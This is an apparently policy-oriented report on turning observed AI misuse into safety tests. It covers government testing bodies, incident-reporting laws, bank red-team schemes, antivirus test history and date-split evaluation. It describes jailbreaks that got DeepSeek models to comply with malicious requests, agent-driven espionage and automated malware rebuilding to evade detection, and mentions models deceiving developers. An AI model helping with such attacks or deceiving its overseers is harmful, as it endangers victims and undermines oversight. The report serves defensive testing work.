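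The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name in use by October, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

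NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to lead unclassified tests for national security risks, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre develops its methods with other agencies, including the intelligence services. It does this partly through a taskforce that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced in 2024. The taskforce's founding members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the agency that protects civilian government networks. Members work together on new tests and red teaming.

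The centre also gets early access to models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Officials who have seen secret intelligence could therefore help test a model before its public release.

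The centre's published tests are more ordinary. In September 2025 it tested the safeguards of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone could already download. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most resistant DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model was already available as a service, but its weights were not due for release until 27 July. Testing at that point is useful because a developer can still change its plans to release the weights.

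President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a larger role. It requires officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence.

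The NSA could build such a test around attacks it has watched in secret, which no company could do. But 30 days is probably too short to build a good test from new intelligence, though it is long enough to run an existing one.

### What remains secret

Neither government has published an example of a specific piece of intelligence leading to a specific test. The American threshold and the test for it are classified. The order requires officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model crossed the threshold without learning which ability was responsible.

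Even the rules for taking part have been hard to obtain. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were already facing a lawsuit over the secrecy.

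In June, officials reportedly told the American centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the claim from a Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed sources. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two senior White House officials about the reported pause. The centre has since published more assessments, but the ones NIST lists are all of Chinese models. Its early-access agreements are mainly with American companies, so the public sees least of the testing that most resembles a pre-deployment evaluation.

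The UK AI Security Institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. For its first two years, it mostly shared results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the findings inform the institute's work with companies and national security partners, but says little about what information those partners give the institute.

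Some of the methods are becoming public. CAISSI is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. FedScoop reports that Scale AI has published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the centre. Developers could use the guidance and the benchmark without seeing any misuse intelligence.

### Duties to report incidents

Governments can learn about misuse from AI developers as well as from spies and detectives, because some laws now require developers to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires this of companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very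 large amounts of computing power.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, if a model directly or indirectly led to them | Harm from a "catastrophic risk"; tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
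| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whether misuse by outsiders counts | Yes, if it leads to one of these harms | Yes, but usually only if the harm is catastrophic |
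| Whether tests must change afterwards | Companies must take incidents into account and may have to repeat their risk assessment | No specific duty |

The European reports could be very useful to testers. A company has to describe the harm and the chain of events, and analyse the root cause, including what the user typed, what the model produced and how any safeguards failed or were bypassed. It must also describe related patterns, such as near misses. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of the incident ending.

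However, much recorded misuse would fall below the European thresholds. A few hundred fake posts about a Kenyan minister, for example, almost certainly would not meet them. A break-in like GTG-1002's would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a romance scam might qualify if the losses were large enough to count as serious harm to property.

California's threshold is much higher. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the ShinyHunters affiliates' theft from 40 organisations counted as one incident, the victims would have to lose more than $25 million each on average to reach the $1 billion threshold. For a cyberattack, the law also requires that the model acted without meaningful human oversight. In most of Anthropic's September 2026 cases, the attackers chose the targets themselves,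 so a company could argue that even a very expensive attack of that kind didn't qualify.

The European Code and the California act also differ in how incidents affect tests. Companies that sign the Code must consider serious incidents and near misses when they identify risks. If an incident materially undermines their reasons for accepting a model's risks, they must update the report that justifies its release. That update could easily require new tests, but the Code doesn't require a company to turn each incident into a test scenario. The California act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to review that framework every year. A company could meet the act's requirements after an incident without changing its tests.

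Neither law requires the authority to pass a report to other developers. California will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027, but it may be too general to build a test from. Outside checks might help a little, because an evaluator who knew about an incident could ask why the next model's tests didn't cover it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Code requires qualified external evaluators and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance with it.

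### Sharing between companies

Developers can share what they know without a law requiring it. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that they had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that discovers a new jailbreak could warn the others before they release their next models.

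Information shared this way could reach testers much faster than a report to a regulator, and sharing it has no $1 billion threshold. But members decide what to share, and the public can't see the exchanges or tell whether members have used the shared information to build tests. Some important developers also aren't members, including the Chinese makers of DeepSeek and Qwen.

### How central banks test banks

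Financial regulators have a working system for turning intelligence about attackers into tests. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, after deciding that ordinary security tests didn't imitate the attackers most dangerous to banks. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. EU law now requires the most important financial firms to undergo similar tests, normally at least once every three years.

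To start a test, the bank and its regulator identify the services whose failure would do the most damage, such as payments. Only a small group there knows about the test, so that the bank's security staff behave normally.

This step is harder to apply to an AI model because attackers target a bank directly, but use an AI developer's tool against somebody else. The services worth protecting therefore belong to hospitals, voters or people on dating apps. A developer could start with kinds of harm instead, but it would have to leave many out, and the people most at risk would have no say in the choice.

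Next, an intelligence company studies the bank from outside to find out what an attacker could learn about its staff and systems. The company then reports on who is likely to attack and how they usually work. In CBEST, the company can draw on government intelligence as well as its own, but much of its material is commercial or public, so useful threat intelligence does not have to be secret.

A report on one bank might identify a handful of likely attackers, but a report on everyone who might misuse a popular model would be either enormous or too general to help testers. TIBER-EU offers a partial solution in its optional report on threats to a country's whole financial sector, which the intelligence company can use as a starting point for each bank. A government could write a similar report on AI misuse and give it to every developer, and each developer would then add its own investigators'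 findings.

The penetration testers then turn the intelligence into detailed attack scenarios. They normally work in a separate team, often at a different company. This separation would also suit AI testing, because people who both choose and carry out the attacks may choose ones they already know how to do, a form of the mirroring that Goldstein and Sastry warn about. Rodriguez and colleagues picked challenges that a supplier already had in its library. Under a system like CBEST, the threat report would come first, and the testers would have to build tests to match it.

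The testers attack the bank's live systems, typically for about three months under TIBER-EU. If they get stuck, the few people who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so that they can still test the later defences. Similarly, if a model refuses the first step of a fraud, AI testers could complete that step by hand and see whether the monitor catches the rest.

An unreleased model has no live users, but the developer's systems for detecting misuse and banning users often exist already. Testers could simulate misuse on the current service without warning the company's investigators, and record how long detection takes and whether a banned user can return. The developer would learn more about its monitoring than about the new model, which might behave differently.

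Account bans are a particular problem for such a test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which staff of the British institute helped to write, suggests letting testers keep their accounts but telling them when they would have been banned. The developer then adds the time that getting a new account would take. For example, if a tester needs 10 hours to obtain a harmful answer and would have been banned twice on the way, and a separate test shows that replacing an account takes 5 hours, the developer would record 20 hours of effort.

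After a bank test, the attackers and defenders review the attack together. The bank agrees a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its regulator follows up. This review and follow-up is probably the most valuable part to copy, and in principle the easiest, since it doesn't depend on what the testers attacked. A developer could share the findings with a regulator and rerun the failed scenarios before the next release. But most AI developers currently have no regulator that routinely supervises them as closely as a central bank supervises a large bank.

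The timetable is poorly suited to AI models. A test every three years would miss dozens of them, and a three-month test might take longer than the gap between two releases. A developer would do better to update the threat report regularly, use it for several models, and run only the most relevant scenarios on each one.

### Obstacles to sharing

Secrecy is the main obstacle for governments. A detailed scenario can reveal how an intelligence service learned of an attack, and a spy on the developer's staff might see it. Testing in a classified setting protects the source but prevents most of the developer's engineers from studying the failure. Giving a few of them security clearances would help. For many tests, removing the source and keeping the method may be enough, as when the police experts checked the fraud prompts without handing over case files. But this makes the tests less realistic,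 because the odd details that would identify a case may also be what made it succeed.

Sharing information in the other direction, from companies to the state, raises privacy concerns. A government that collected users' conversations to improve tests could also use them to watch people, and an innocent user might never find out. Companies can reduce this risk by reporting methods of misuse without the conversations themselves, at least until they suspect a serious crime. The British institute avoids more of this risk by using anonymised open data, but criminals who take care to hide will probably be rare in data that anyone can read. The institute's research agenda also includes a plan to study criminal prompts with developers and police, which would be more informative but need stricter controls.

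Competition law can make companies wary of sharing misuse information, because regulators dislike rivals discussing customers or future products. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Such information is usually technical and does not include prices. The same reasoning should apply to a description of a new jailbreak. It applies less clearly if companies also agree to turn away the same customers or delay the same kind of model.

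Companies also have commercial reasons not to report misuse. A report can embarrass the company that files it, while a competitor that looks less hard has nothing to report. Mandatory reporting helps only partly, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Independent tests of how well companies detect misuse would make it harder for them to benefit from not looking.

Charnock and colleagues consider similar fears about letting outside assessors work in a developer's offices with the same kind of access as employees. They focus mainly on how developers use AI internally, but an assessor with this access could also read misuse records that the company would never send out. Bank examiners already work on site. To protect trade secrets, the researchers suggest vetting assessors, supervising them, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. To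 limit legal and reputational damage, they would let the developer see a report before publication and remove sensitive details, but not findings that are merely unflattering. The assessor would have to tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

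## How long observed abuse takes to change a test

A developer can have all the information it needs about an attack and still release a model that nobody has tested against it, because turning a case into a test takes time. The delay, counted from the first real case, has four parts. Someone has to detect the misuse. Investigators then have to pass what they know to testers, or publish it so that testers elsewhere can use it. The testers have to build a scenario and check that it measures what they want. Finally, they have to wait for a new model to test.

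### Which parts outsiders can date

Companies sometimes reveal how long an actor was active before they stepped in. Anthropic reported that one ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month. These figures cover only people the company caught, so they can understate the delay between the first abuse and its detection. If the first ten people to try something go unnoticed, the delay still starts with the first of them.

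The time from detection to publication varies a lot. Anthropic took about two months to disclose the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Its next collection, published on 10 September 2026, covered operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), so a case could have waited anywhere from ten days to about nine months. Anthropic's own testers could have heard about a case on the first day, but most testers elsewhere had to wait for the report. The European reporting deadlines are much shorter, but those reports go to the authorities.

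Outsiders learn least about how long it takes to build a scenario. Anthropic first reported results from its simulated influence campaign on 7 April 2026 and had reworked the method by 24 July. If the rework began after the April report, it took at most three and a half months, and it started from an existing simulation.

The wait for the next model is the easiest part to measure, because release dates are public.

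### Four kinds of misuse and their tests

For each kind of misuse, the table compares the date of a published report with the date of the first closely matching test in Anthropic's system cards.

| Kind of misuse | Reported | First close match | Approximate gap | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations using AI | May 2024, by OpenAI | Simulated campaign, April 2026 | 23 months | Inferred |
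| Ransomware written with Claude | August 2025 | Ransomware tasks for Claude Code, April 2026 | 8 months | Inferred |
| Romance scams using AI | August 2025 | Simulated scam conversations, September 2025 | 1 month | Inferred |
| Espionage carried out largely by an agent | November 2025 | None in the September 2026 card | Over 9 months | None |

The start and end dates of these gaps are both approximate. The misuse began before anyone reported it, so the true lag started earlier. A company may run a test for months before publishing results, so a card's date is the latest the test could have come into use. The time from when investigators handed over a case to the card's date would be an upper limit on the delay inside the company, but none of these hand-over dates is public.

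The romance scams show that publication dates can be misleading. In the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described test conversations that covered a whole scam, including choosing victims, building a false identity and automating the messages. Anthropic ran these conversations throughout the model's training, so it probably started building them before the August report came out. It had redesigned its conversation tests to reflect "high risk, real-world harmful usage", which is some evidence that real cases influenced them, but it didn't connect these conversations to the romance scam bot in the August report.

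For ransomware, the gap depends on how closely a test must match the observed abuse. In May 2025, three months before the ransomware case became public, Anthropic was already testing whether models would explain how to develop ransomware that spreads through a company's network, so there was no lag if that test counts as a match.

In April 2026, Anthropic added 12 harder malicious requests to its Claude Code test, some of them for ransomware. Models it had already released didn't consistently refuse the ransomware requests, a weakness the earlier version of the test had missed. If the test had 61 malicious requests in April, as it did in September, a model that refused all 49 old ones and none of the new ones would have scored 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81% and Opus 4.6 scored 83%, so the new requests may account for most of their failures.

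The tests that most closely match the GTG-1002 espionage campaign predate Anthropic's disclosure of it. The Sonnet 4.5 card, published in the month Anthropic detected the campaign, includes tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. A year later, all four capability benchmarks in the Fable 5.1 card measured the ability to exploit software flaws. Anthropic may have continued the other tests without reporting them there. Still, a developer that counts the tests it has added but ignores those it has dropped will overestimate how well its testing keeps up with misuse.

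In the one documented example of observed misuse shaping a test, Anthropic modified some "actual harm cases" that it had found by monitoring its services and used them in its May 2025 computer-use tests. It didn't say when those cases happened, so outsiders can't calculate how long the change took. Developers could easily fix this by stating in each system card when they last changed a test and the month of the newest case that influenced it, which would tell attackers very little.

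### How many models come out in the meantime

The cost of a delay depends on how often a developer releases models:

releases tested with the old suite ≈ lag × release rate

If a developer takes nine months (39 weeks) to update a test and releases a model every six weeks, it will release about six models before the updated test is ready.

Anthropic released models faster than that in 2026. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the website LessWrong, places Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8 after it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If each Fable model and its Mythos twin count as one release, Anthropic made nine releases in 216 days, an average of one every 27 days. At that rate, about ten models would come out during a nine-month lag.

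Anthropic had previously released models more slowly. Between the August 2025 report and the new ransomware tasks in April 2026, it released at least four: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At the later pace, it would have released about nine in those eight months. A developer that speeds up its releases therefore has to update its tests faster too, or more models will come out before the tests reflect the abuse it has observed.

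The number of releases is only a rough guide to risk. A small model weaker than one already on the market may add little danger, and one large jump in ability can matter more than ten minor updates. A new filter may also protect a model that nobody has tested against the latest attacks.

One advantage of frequent releases is that a finished test doesn't wait long for a model. The five gaps between Anthropic's releases from 9 June to 9 November ranged from 21 to 48 days. A test finished on a random day in that period would have waited about 17 days on average for a release, plus the time between the start of final testing and launch. Most of a lag of several months must therefore come before the test is finished.

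New models don't always get new tests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with "largely the same" agentic safety tests as Fable 5, released 12 weeks earlier, and Opus 5. The card for Sonnet 5, which came out between Fable 5 and Opus 5, lists the same three tests of malicious use by agents. Meanwhile, Anthropic's investigators were still disrupting some of the operations that the company made public nine days after the Fable 5.1 card.

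Keeping the same tests makes the models easier to compare, and "largely" allows for some changes. But the description of the suite doesn't show which of that summer's cases, if any, were reflected in the tests by September.

### How long a test stays useful

A test introduced long after the abuse became known may be useful only briefly. Influence operations using AI had been public knowledge for 23 months before the simulated influence campaign was introduced as a test. The test seemed saturated by 1 September, 147 days (just under five months) after Anthropic first reported results from it. The reworked version lasted only 39 days, from the Opus 5 card to the Fable 5.1 card.

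Some of that 23-month delay probably did little harm, because the models of 2024 were much worse at long tasks and a simulation built then might have produced only low scores. A capability evaluation becomes urgent as models approach the ability it measures, but a safeguard evaluation is useful as soon as the misuse begins, because a model can help with one harmful request long before it can run a whole operation.

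Saturation also matters less for safeguard evaluations, because they can still offer reassurance that saturated capability evaluations can't. By September 2025, Anthropic considered its tests of single harmful requests close to saturated, since Sonnet 4.5 gave harmless responses 99.29% of the time. It still found them useful for checking that a new model hadn't become worse.

Developers therefore need to start on a replacement early. If a simulation takes four months to build and stays useful for five, work on its successor has to begin a month after the first version comes into use. Otherwise new models will come out while no test can set an upper bound on the ability.

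Anthropic was still developing a successor to the campaign test on 1 September. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Unless the new simulation was finished unusually quickly, Opus 5.5 came out during such a gap.

### Ways to shorten the delay

Developers can change some tests quickly. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment tests, which look for misconduct by the model itself, to include "scenarios modeled on real incidents". Three weeks earlier, the company had cited recently disclosed incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations as a reason it was less certain about alignment risk. If the new scenarios drew on those incidents, the hand-over and building stages took weeks or a few months at most. Misuse by outsiders is harder to turn into a test because the developer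 may have only part of the record, but building the scenario itself need not take eight months.

Updating filters first protects the public soonest, because a developer can put a new filter in front of every model it runs without waiting for a release. After the extortion case in August 2025, Anthropic began developing another detection method and a classifier for that type of activity. It also shared technical indicators with partners, but didn't mention a new test.

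Without added safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 52% of innocent-sounding requests to work on files that contained malicious code. When Anthropic added better instructions and a reminder to check each file, the model refused 96%. Neither change required retraining.

A developer who stops there without testing the filter doesn't know how much misuse it misses or how much legitimate work it blocks. How well a safeguard works can also change from one model to the next. By April 2026, Anthropic had found that the file reminder gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview no extra protection. A filter also leaves the model's own weakness in place, so anyone who gets past the filter can still exploit it.

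A developer can run a new scenario immediately on the models people are already using, where a failure matters most, instead of saving it for the next launch. Anthropic did a version of this when it ran the new ransomware tasks on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although it reported the results alongside a new model.

Scores from a revised test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Opus 4.6's score on the Claude Code test, for example, fell because the test had become harder. Reporting results for the old and new requests separately would solve this. Publishing a failure can also show attackers which model to use, so the developer may need to fix the weakness first.

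If testers run a new scenario while a model is still being trained, developers have time to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic did this with its Claude 4 models in 2025, when experts passed their findings to the staff training the models. For Sonnet 4.5, the company ran more of the tests automatically as training progressed.

Results from an unfinished model can be poor predictors of how the final one will behave. Early versions of Opus 4 readily followed harmful instructions, and one of the fixes was to restore a set of training data that Anthropic had accidentally left out. Testers therefore have to repeat the test on the finished model. Even then, a good score may show only that the model has learned to handle the scenario tested, so testers need to withhold some scenarios from the training staff.

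Keeping scenario templates ready can shorten the time it takes to add newly observed abuse to a test. In most of the conversation tests for Sonnet 4.5, testers wrote the user's first message and some guidance on tactics, and software generated the rest of the user's messages in a conversation of up to 15 turns. Each scenario had its own marking scheme. To add a newly discovered scam, testers would have to write only an opening message, a description of the scammer's methods and a marking scheme, which might take only days.

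However, a quickly written marking scheme can be wrong, and even a correct one may leave out a lot. When Anthropic tested the older Sonnet 4 on these conversations, the model failed between 20% and 40% of them in several areas of risk. The scheme counted serious and trivial failures alike, so those figures don't show how dangerous the model was. Experts have to read the failed conversations to judge that, which takes up some of the time saved.

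Testers also have to run each scenario more than once, which adds time. Anthropic generated ten conversations for each scenario and found that the same model sometimes behaved differently from one conversation to the next. If a model fails in 10% of conversations, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Templates work best when a new case resembles an old one. A conversation template would be of little use for GTG-1002, because the danger came from what Claude did on the victims' networks. Developers could keep a simulated network ready as well, and change the attacker's goal, the defences and the tools for each new case. But fitting a very new method into an existing template may remove the part that made it worth testing.

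A developer could get much of the speed of frequent updates without losing comparability by maintaining two sets of tests. A core set would change only once or twice a year, so its scores would be comparable between models. A provisional set would take in new cases within weeks. Testers would use failures on the provisional set to decide what to investigate, and would move a scenario into the core set once experts had checked it. Until then, a pass would be weak evidence that the model is safe, since an unrealistic scenario or an overly lenient grader can let a model pass a hastily built test.

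## Testing against attackers not yet seen

Even if a developer added every new case to its tests on the day investigators found it, the tests would cover only misuse that had already happened. This may not matter much for a minor update, but it could matter a lot for a model far stronger than the last one. The worry goes like this:

1. Developers draw their misuse tests from recorded cases.
2. Those cases show what people did with older, weaker models.
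3. A stronger model makes some new kinds of misuse worthwhile.
4. A stronger model can therefore pass the tests and still be open to those new kinds.

The first step of the argument is only partly true. OpenAI's production benchmarks and Anthropic's election prompts come from observed use, so the argument applies to them directly. Exploit benchmarks don't depend on anything attackers have done, so a developer that runs both kinds of test is less exposed.

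### How far the record reaches

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class. The record of observed misuse therefore contains almost nothing about how people would misuse that class for hacking, fraud or propaganda.

Anthropic says these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may explain the gap. But Fable 5 had been on general release only since 9 June, and the report covers activity Anthropic disrupted up to August, so investigators had less than twelve weeks to catch anyone misusing it. Attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough, or avoided detection. An opinion piece, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, suggests some people may be saving their best ways around safeguards for more capable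 models.

The third step is harder to judge because attackers mostly keep using the same techniques. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques barely changed over the year they studied. The most common tactics, such as avoiding detection, were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users. A test built from the first six months of their data would have covered most of what people asked for in the next six.

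However, the researchers' method of measuring attackers' habits made those habits look more stable than they were. They matched everything to existing categories in the MITRE catalogue, which has no entry for a model running an attack by itself, so such an attack could appear in the data only as its familiar parts. GTG-1002 looked much like dozens of medium-risk users when judged by its techniques alone.

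Suppose a tester had collected cases until the end of August 2025 and written one task for each common technique. The tasks would probably have covered many of the techniques used by GTG-1002, a group Anthropic detected about two weeks later, but not the automation that made the group dangerous. A tester who read individual cases would have had more warning, because the extortionist in Anthropic's August report had already used Claude Code to attack many organisations.

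The Russian-linked espionage group in Anthropic's September report also combined an old habit with a new ability. Hackers have always tried to hide their tools from security software, but in the past, when defenders learned to recognise a tool, its makers had to spend time building another. This group had AI agents watch for detection and automatically rebuild the tools until security products no longer recognised them. A test that asked a model to disguise one program once would cover the old habit but wouldn't measure how much the attackers gained from repeating the process without human effort.

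Past cases are a fairly good guide to what attackers will want, but a worse guide to how much of the work a new model will do for them. Testers can partly account for this by giving the model a goal from a past case without the human help. This approach still misses goals that nobody has pursued because they used to take too much work.

### What antivirus testers learned

Antivirus testers faced the same problem decades earlier, and some measured it. In the 1990s, thousands of computer viruses existed, but only a small share seemed to infect ordinary users. Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started the WildList to record which ones did. Volunteers sent in reports, and testing organisations began certifying products that detected every virus on the main part of the list.

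The list gave companies a clear standard to meet. Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007) defended it on those grounds, arguing that it had consistently improved detection across the industry.

The list also had strong selection effects. Bontchev's 1999 paper *The WildList—Still Useful?* describes an experiment by another researcher, Alan Solomon. Reports of a virus called Cascade had almost stopped, and some people thought it had died out. Solomon deliberately released a version of his antivirus product that didn't remove Cascade, and he received a flood of reports. Users had been encountering the virus all along but hadn't reported it because their software removed it.

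Another virus uploaded a file to Bontchev's company whenever it spread, and he concluded from these files that it had infected tens of thousands of machines. The company received only two reports of the virus that included the sample the list required.

Bontchev also thought people misread the test results. The list contained two or three hundred viruses, out of more than 43,000 known, and most products detected nearly all of them. In his view, a product might pass and still be poor, though one that failed wasn't worth considering. One large antivirus company had announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses. But anyone could download the others, and one of his company's customers had 3,500 workstations infected after somebody did.

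In 2007 the WildList still covered only malware that copies itself, such as viruses and worms, although criminals had largely moved to Trojan horses, which don't. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, cited one security company's figures, in which Trojans made up 83% of new malware and worms 8%. Their own laboratory was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. The WildList had added an average of 13 entries a month since 1995, and additions had been falling since 2005, so someone who looked only at the list might have thought the problem was shrinking.

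The list was also 40 to 70 days out of date when it appeared. Many certifiers then used a three-month-old edition to give companies time to catch up, so a sample could be five months old before anyone tested a product on it.

*AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007) reported that vendors and testers at a workshop that year agreed almost unanimously that the list no longer measured how well a product protected its users. A Microsoft employee said the industry had kept the tests because they were easy to pass. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin asked why, in that case, some products failed them in every review. Both had a point, because the tests could still identify bad products but were a poor way to find good ones.

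### Freezing a product and waiting

Marx and Dessmann suggested using archived updates to test each product as it was before the latest list came out. In this kind of test, called a retrospective test, testers freeze a product on a certain date, collect malware that first appears afterwards, and see how much of it the product stops.

AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, ran such tests for years. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), it stopped updating twelve products on 3 March 2015 and tried them on 1,463 malware samples that appeared shortly afterwards. Its *File Detection Test March 2015* (2015) tested eleven of the twelve that same month on malware already in circulation. The table shows seven of those eleven.

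| Product | Malware already in circulation | Later malware, with the product frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99.7% | 99% |
| Kaspersky | 99.9% | 92% |
| ESET | 98.6% | 86% |
| Avast | 99.4% | 67% |
| Lavasoft | 99.7% | 53% |
| Fortinet | 99.6% | 51% |
| ThreatTrack | 98.9% | 47% |

All eleven products scored between 98.6% and 99.9% on circulating malware, but their scores on later malware ranged from 47% to 99%. ESET scored lowest of the eleven on circulating malware but did better than most of the others listed here on later malware. Bitdefender and Lavasoft had identical scores on circulating malware, and Lavasoft's product used Bitdefender's scanning engine, yet their scores on later malware were 46 points apart.

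The passage of time doesn't explain all of this, because the products had internet access in the first test but not in the second, and some of them rely heavily on online services. However, the laboratory also ran any malware that the frozen products' scanners missed, which gave the products an extra chance to block it based on its behaviour. The results varied almost as widely a year earlier, when frozen products stopped between 57% and 98% of 1,200 later samples in AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014).

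These tests took a lot of work. AV-Comparatives eventually ran them only once a year, published the results months later, and let vendors decline to take part. Its index of the tests, *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, lists none newer than 2015.

### Why dates matter

Researchers who build malware detectors can make the same mistake even without an old list, by ignoring dates. They usually train a detector on some of their data and test it on the rest. If they divide the data at random, the detector learns from malware newer than some of the test samples.

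Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Training and test apps from mixed dates | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 |
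|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. When researchers mix apps from different dates in both the training and test data, the training data will probably include a relative of almost every malicious app in the test. In real use, a detector has to catch malware from families that didn't exist when its makers trained it.

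Pendlebury and colleagues found two other causes of misleading scores. If the harmless apps are older or newer than the malicious ones, a detector may learn to recognise an app's age instead of its purpose. Using too much malware in the test also inflates the score, because the detector has fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake. One version of MaMaDroid scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were.

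To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, the researchers averaged F1 over the test period. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 in three successive months, they average each neighbouring pair, which gives 0.8 and 0.5, and then average those to get 0.65. Over two years, a third detector, which used deep learning, averaged 0.64 against DREBIN's 0.58, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. The two had scored about the same when the data was split at random.

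Detectors don't always decay this much. In *AsmRAG* (2026), three malware detectors lost 1.7 to 4.3 points of F1, on a scale of 100, between the earliest and latest quarters of a test set covering about a year and a half. All the test samples were newer than the training data, so these figures leave out any initial drop. Regular retraining helps, but the extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently.

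*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) states that anyone making a claim about future performance should test on data from after the training period. It adds that the data needs to cover a long enough time, since a single snapshot can't reveal change, however it is divided.

### A date-split test for AI misuse

Developers could use the same method to find out how well their misuse tests predict what comes next. Testers would choose a cut-off date and write scenarios only from cases that began before it. They would keep a copy of the model, its filters and its instructions as they stood on that date. A year later, they would write more scenarios in the same way from cases that began after the cut-off, and run the frozen system on both sets:

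gap = share of earlier cases handled safely − share of later cases handled safely

Suppose the system handles 95 of 100 earlier cases safely and 80 of 100 later ones. The gap is 15 percentage points, and allowing for chance it is probably between 6 and 24. If similar tests kept giving a similar gap, the developer would know to treat a new model's score of 95% with some caution. With only 20 later cases, the same percentages would give a range from about −3 to 33, so the test couldn't show whether there was a gap. The large threat reports describe only a handful of cases of each kind, so a developer would need its unpublished cases too.

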